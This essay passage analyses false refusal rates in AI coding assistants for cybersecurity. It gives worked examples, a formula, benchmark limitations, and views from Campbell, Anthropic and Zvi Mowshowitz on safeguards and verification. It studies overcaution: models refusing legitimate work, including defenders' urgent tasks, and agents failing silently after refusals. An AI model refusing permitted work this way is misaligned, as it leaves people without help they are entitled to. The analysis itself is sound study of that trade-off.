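Even a false refusal rate of 1% or 2% can block many legitimate requests, because they vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a coding assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and new training raises the share of malicious requests it refuses from 60% to 95% and the share of legitimate requests it refuses from 0.5% to 1.5%. These numbers are invented.

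| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious requests refused | 60 | 95 | +35 |
| Malicious requests fulfilled | 40 | 5 | −35 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 500 | 1,499 | +999 |
| Share of all refusals that are false | 89% | 94% | +5 points |

The assistant refuses about 29 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one it stops. On a typical results table, this would look like an excellent trade because the table would show a 35-point gain and a one-point loss.

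More generally, let $m$ be the share of requests that are malicious, $\Delta_c$ the rise in correct refusals and $\Delta_f$ the rise in false refusals. The number of extra false refusals for each extra correct one is

$$R = \frac{(1-m)\,\Delta_f}{m\,\Delta_c}$$

With the numbers above, $R = (0.999 \times 0.01)/(0.001 \times 0.35) \approx 29$. The training is worthwhile only if fulfilling a malicious request does, on average, at least 29 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one.

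$R$ depends heavily on $m$, which outsiders rarely know. $R$ would be about 3 if one request in 100 were malicious and about 286 if one in 10,000 were. The same model could therefore be too strict for a company's internal programming tool and too lenient for an anonymous public service.

Low false-refusal rates matter more for agents, because one task can involve many requests to the model. If each of 50 steps had an independent 0.5% chance of a false refusal, 22% of tasks would include at least one. At 1.5% per step, 53% would. Real refusals tend to cluster in tasks that look suspicious, so most tasks would have fewer than if refusals were independent, and a few would have many more. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, whereas an agent may fail without anyone noticing.

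### From borderline tests to ordinary traffic

The 0.5% and 1.5% in the example are rates for all legitimate requests, which published tests rarely measure. XSCode and the CyberSecEval false refusal set contain only borderline examples, but most requests from programmers don't look suspicious.

Suppose a model refuses 10% of borderline requests and 0.1% of other legitimate ones, and that 2% of legitimate requests are borderline. The overall false refusal rate is then

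$$0.02 \times 10\% + 0.98 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.3\%$$

In the example with 99,900 legitimate requests, the model would refuse about 300. Applying the 10% rate to all of them would predict nearly 10,000 refusals. A security engineer might still have 10% of their requests refused, because almost all of them could be borderline. The 0.3% average would be too low for that engineer and too high for most other programmers.

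A test's refusal rate also depends on how difficult its designers make the borderline prompts. It will be higher if they keep prompts that models tend to refuse than if they write milder ones. Nobody selected the students' requests at the defence competition for difficulty, but those requests came from people defending against attacks, so 12.2% isn't the refusal rate for ordinary programming either.

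Refusal rates on malicious test requests don't transfer directly to real use. A fixed test usually gives a model one chance to refuse each request, whereas a determined attacker can try again, hide the purpose or switch to another model. Some requests would also have produced broken programs even if the model had complied. Refusing 35 more malicious requests may therefore prevent far fewer than 35 attacks.

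### How much harm each error does

Counting refusals gives the same weight to a student losing a minute and a hospital administrator losing control of a network. Most false refusals probably do little harm, since the programmer can rephrase the request, do the task by hand or use another tool. They do much more harm during an attack, when defenders have little time, and the competition results suggest that models are most likely to refuse some of the work defenders need most.

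The harm from malicious requests varies even more. Many come from people who lack the skill to use the program, or who could easily find the same code elsewhere. A few could lead to theft or disruption affecting thousands of people. The average harm may depend almost entirely on those few cases, so it is very hard to estimate. This is the main reason a developer might reasonably accept far more than 29 false refusals to prevent one harmful answer.

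Campbell and colleagues argue that strict models put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use models without such safeguards while defenders in organisations mostly can't. This argument is strong when freely available models are nearly as good, but weaker for a model that can do what the alternatives can't. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits for a previous version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Denying an attacker that ability could make a real difference, and Anthropic cites the model's greater cyber ability as its reason for leaving the filters on Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin.

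Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to a Fable that sometimes hands over to Opus was using Opus all the time, not an unrestricted Mythos for everyone. By that comparison, even a 5% redirection rate leaves most users better off. He still thinks Anthropic should work to lower the rate to 1% and eventually 0.1%, since nearly all requests are innocent.

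Checking who the user is may help security engineers more than a better filter would. Campbell argues that permission should reach the model through the surrounding system, not through a sentence that anyone can type. Anthropic's verification programme moves towards this by letting organisations that do beneficial cybersecurity work apply to use Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Verification separates out a group that makes very few malicious requests, for whom strict refusals make the least sense. But it only helps those who have applied in advance, and a small organisation may not think to apply until it is already under attack.
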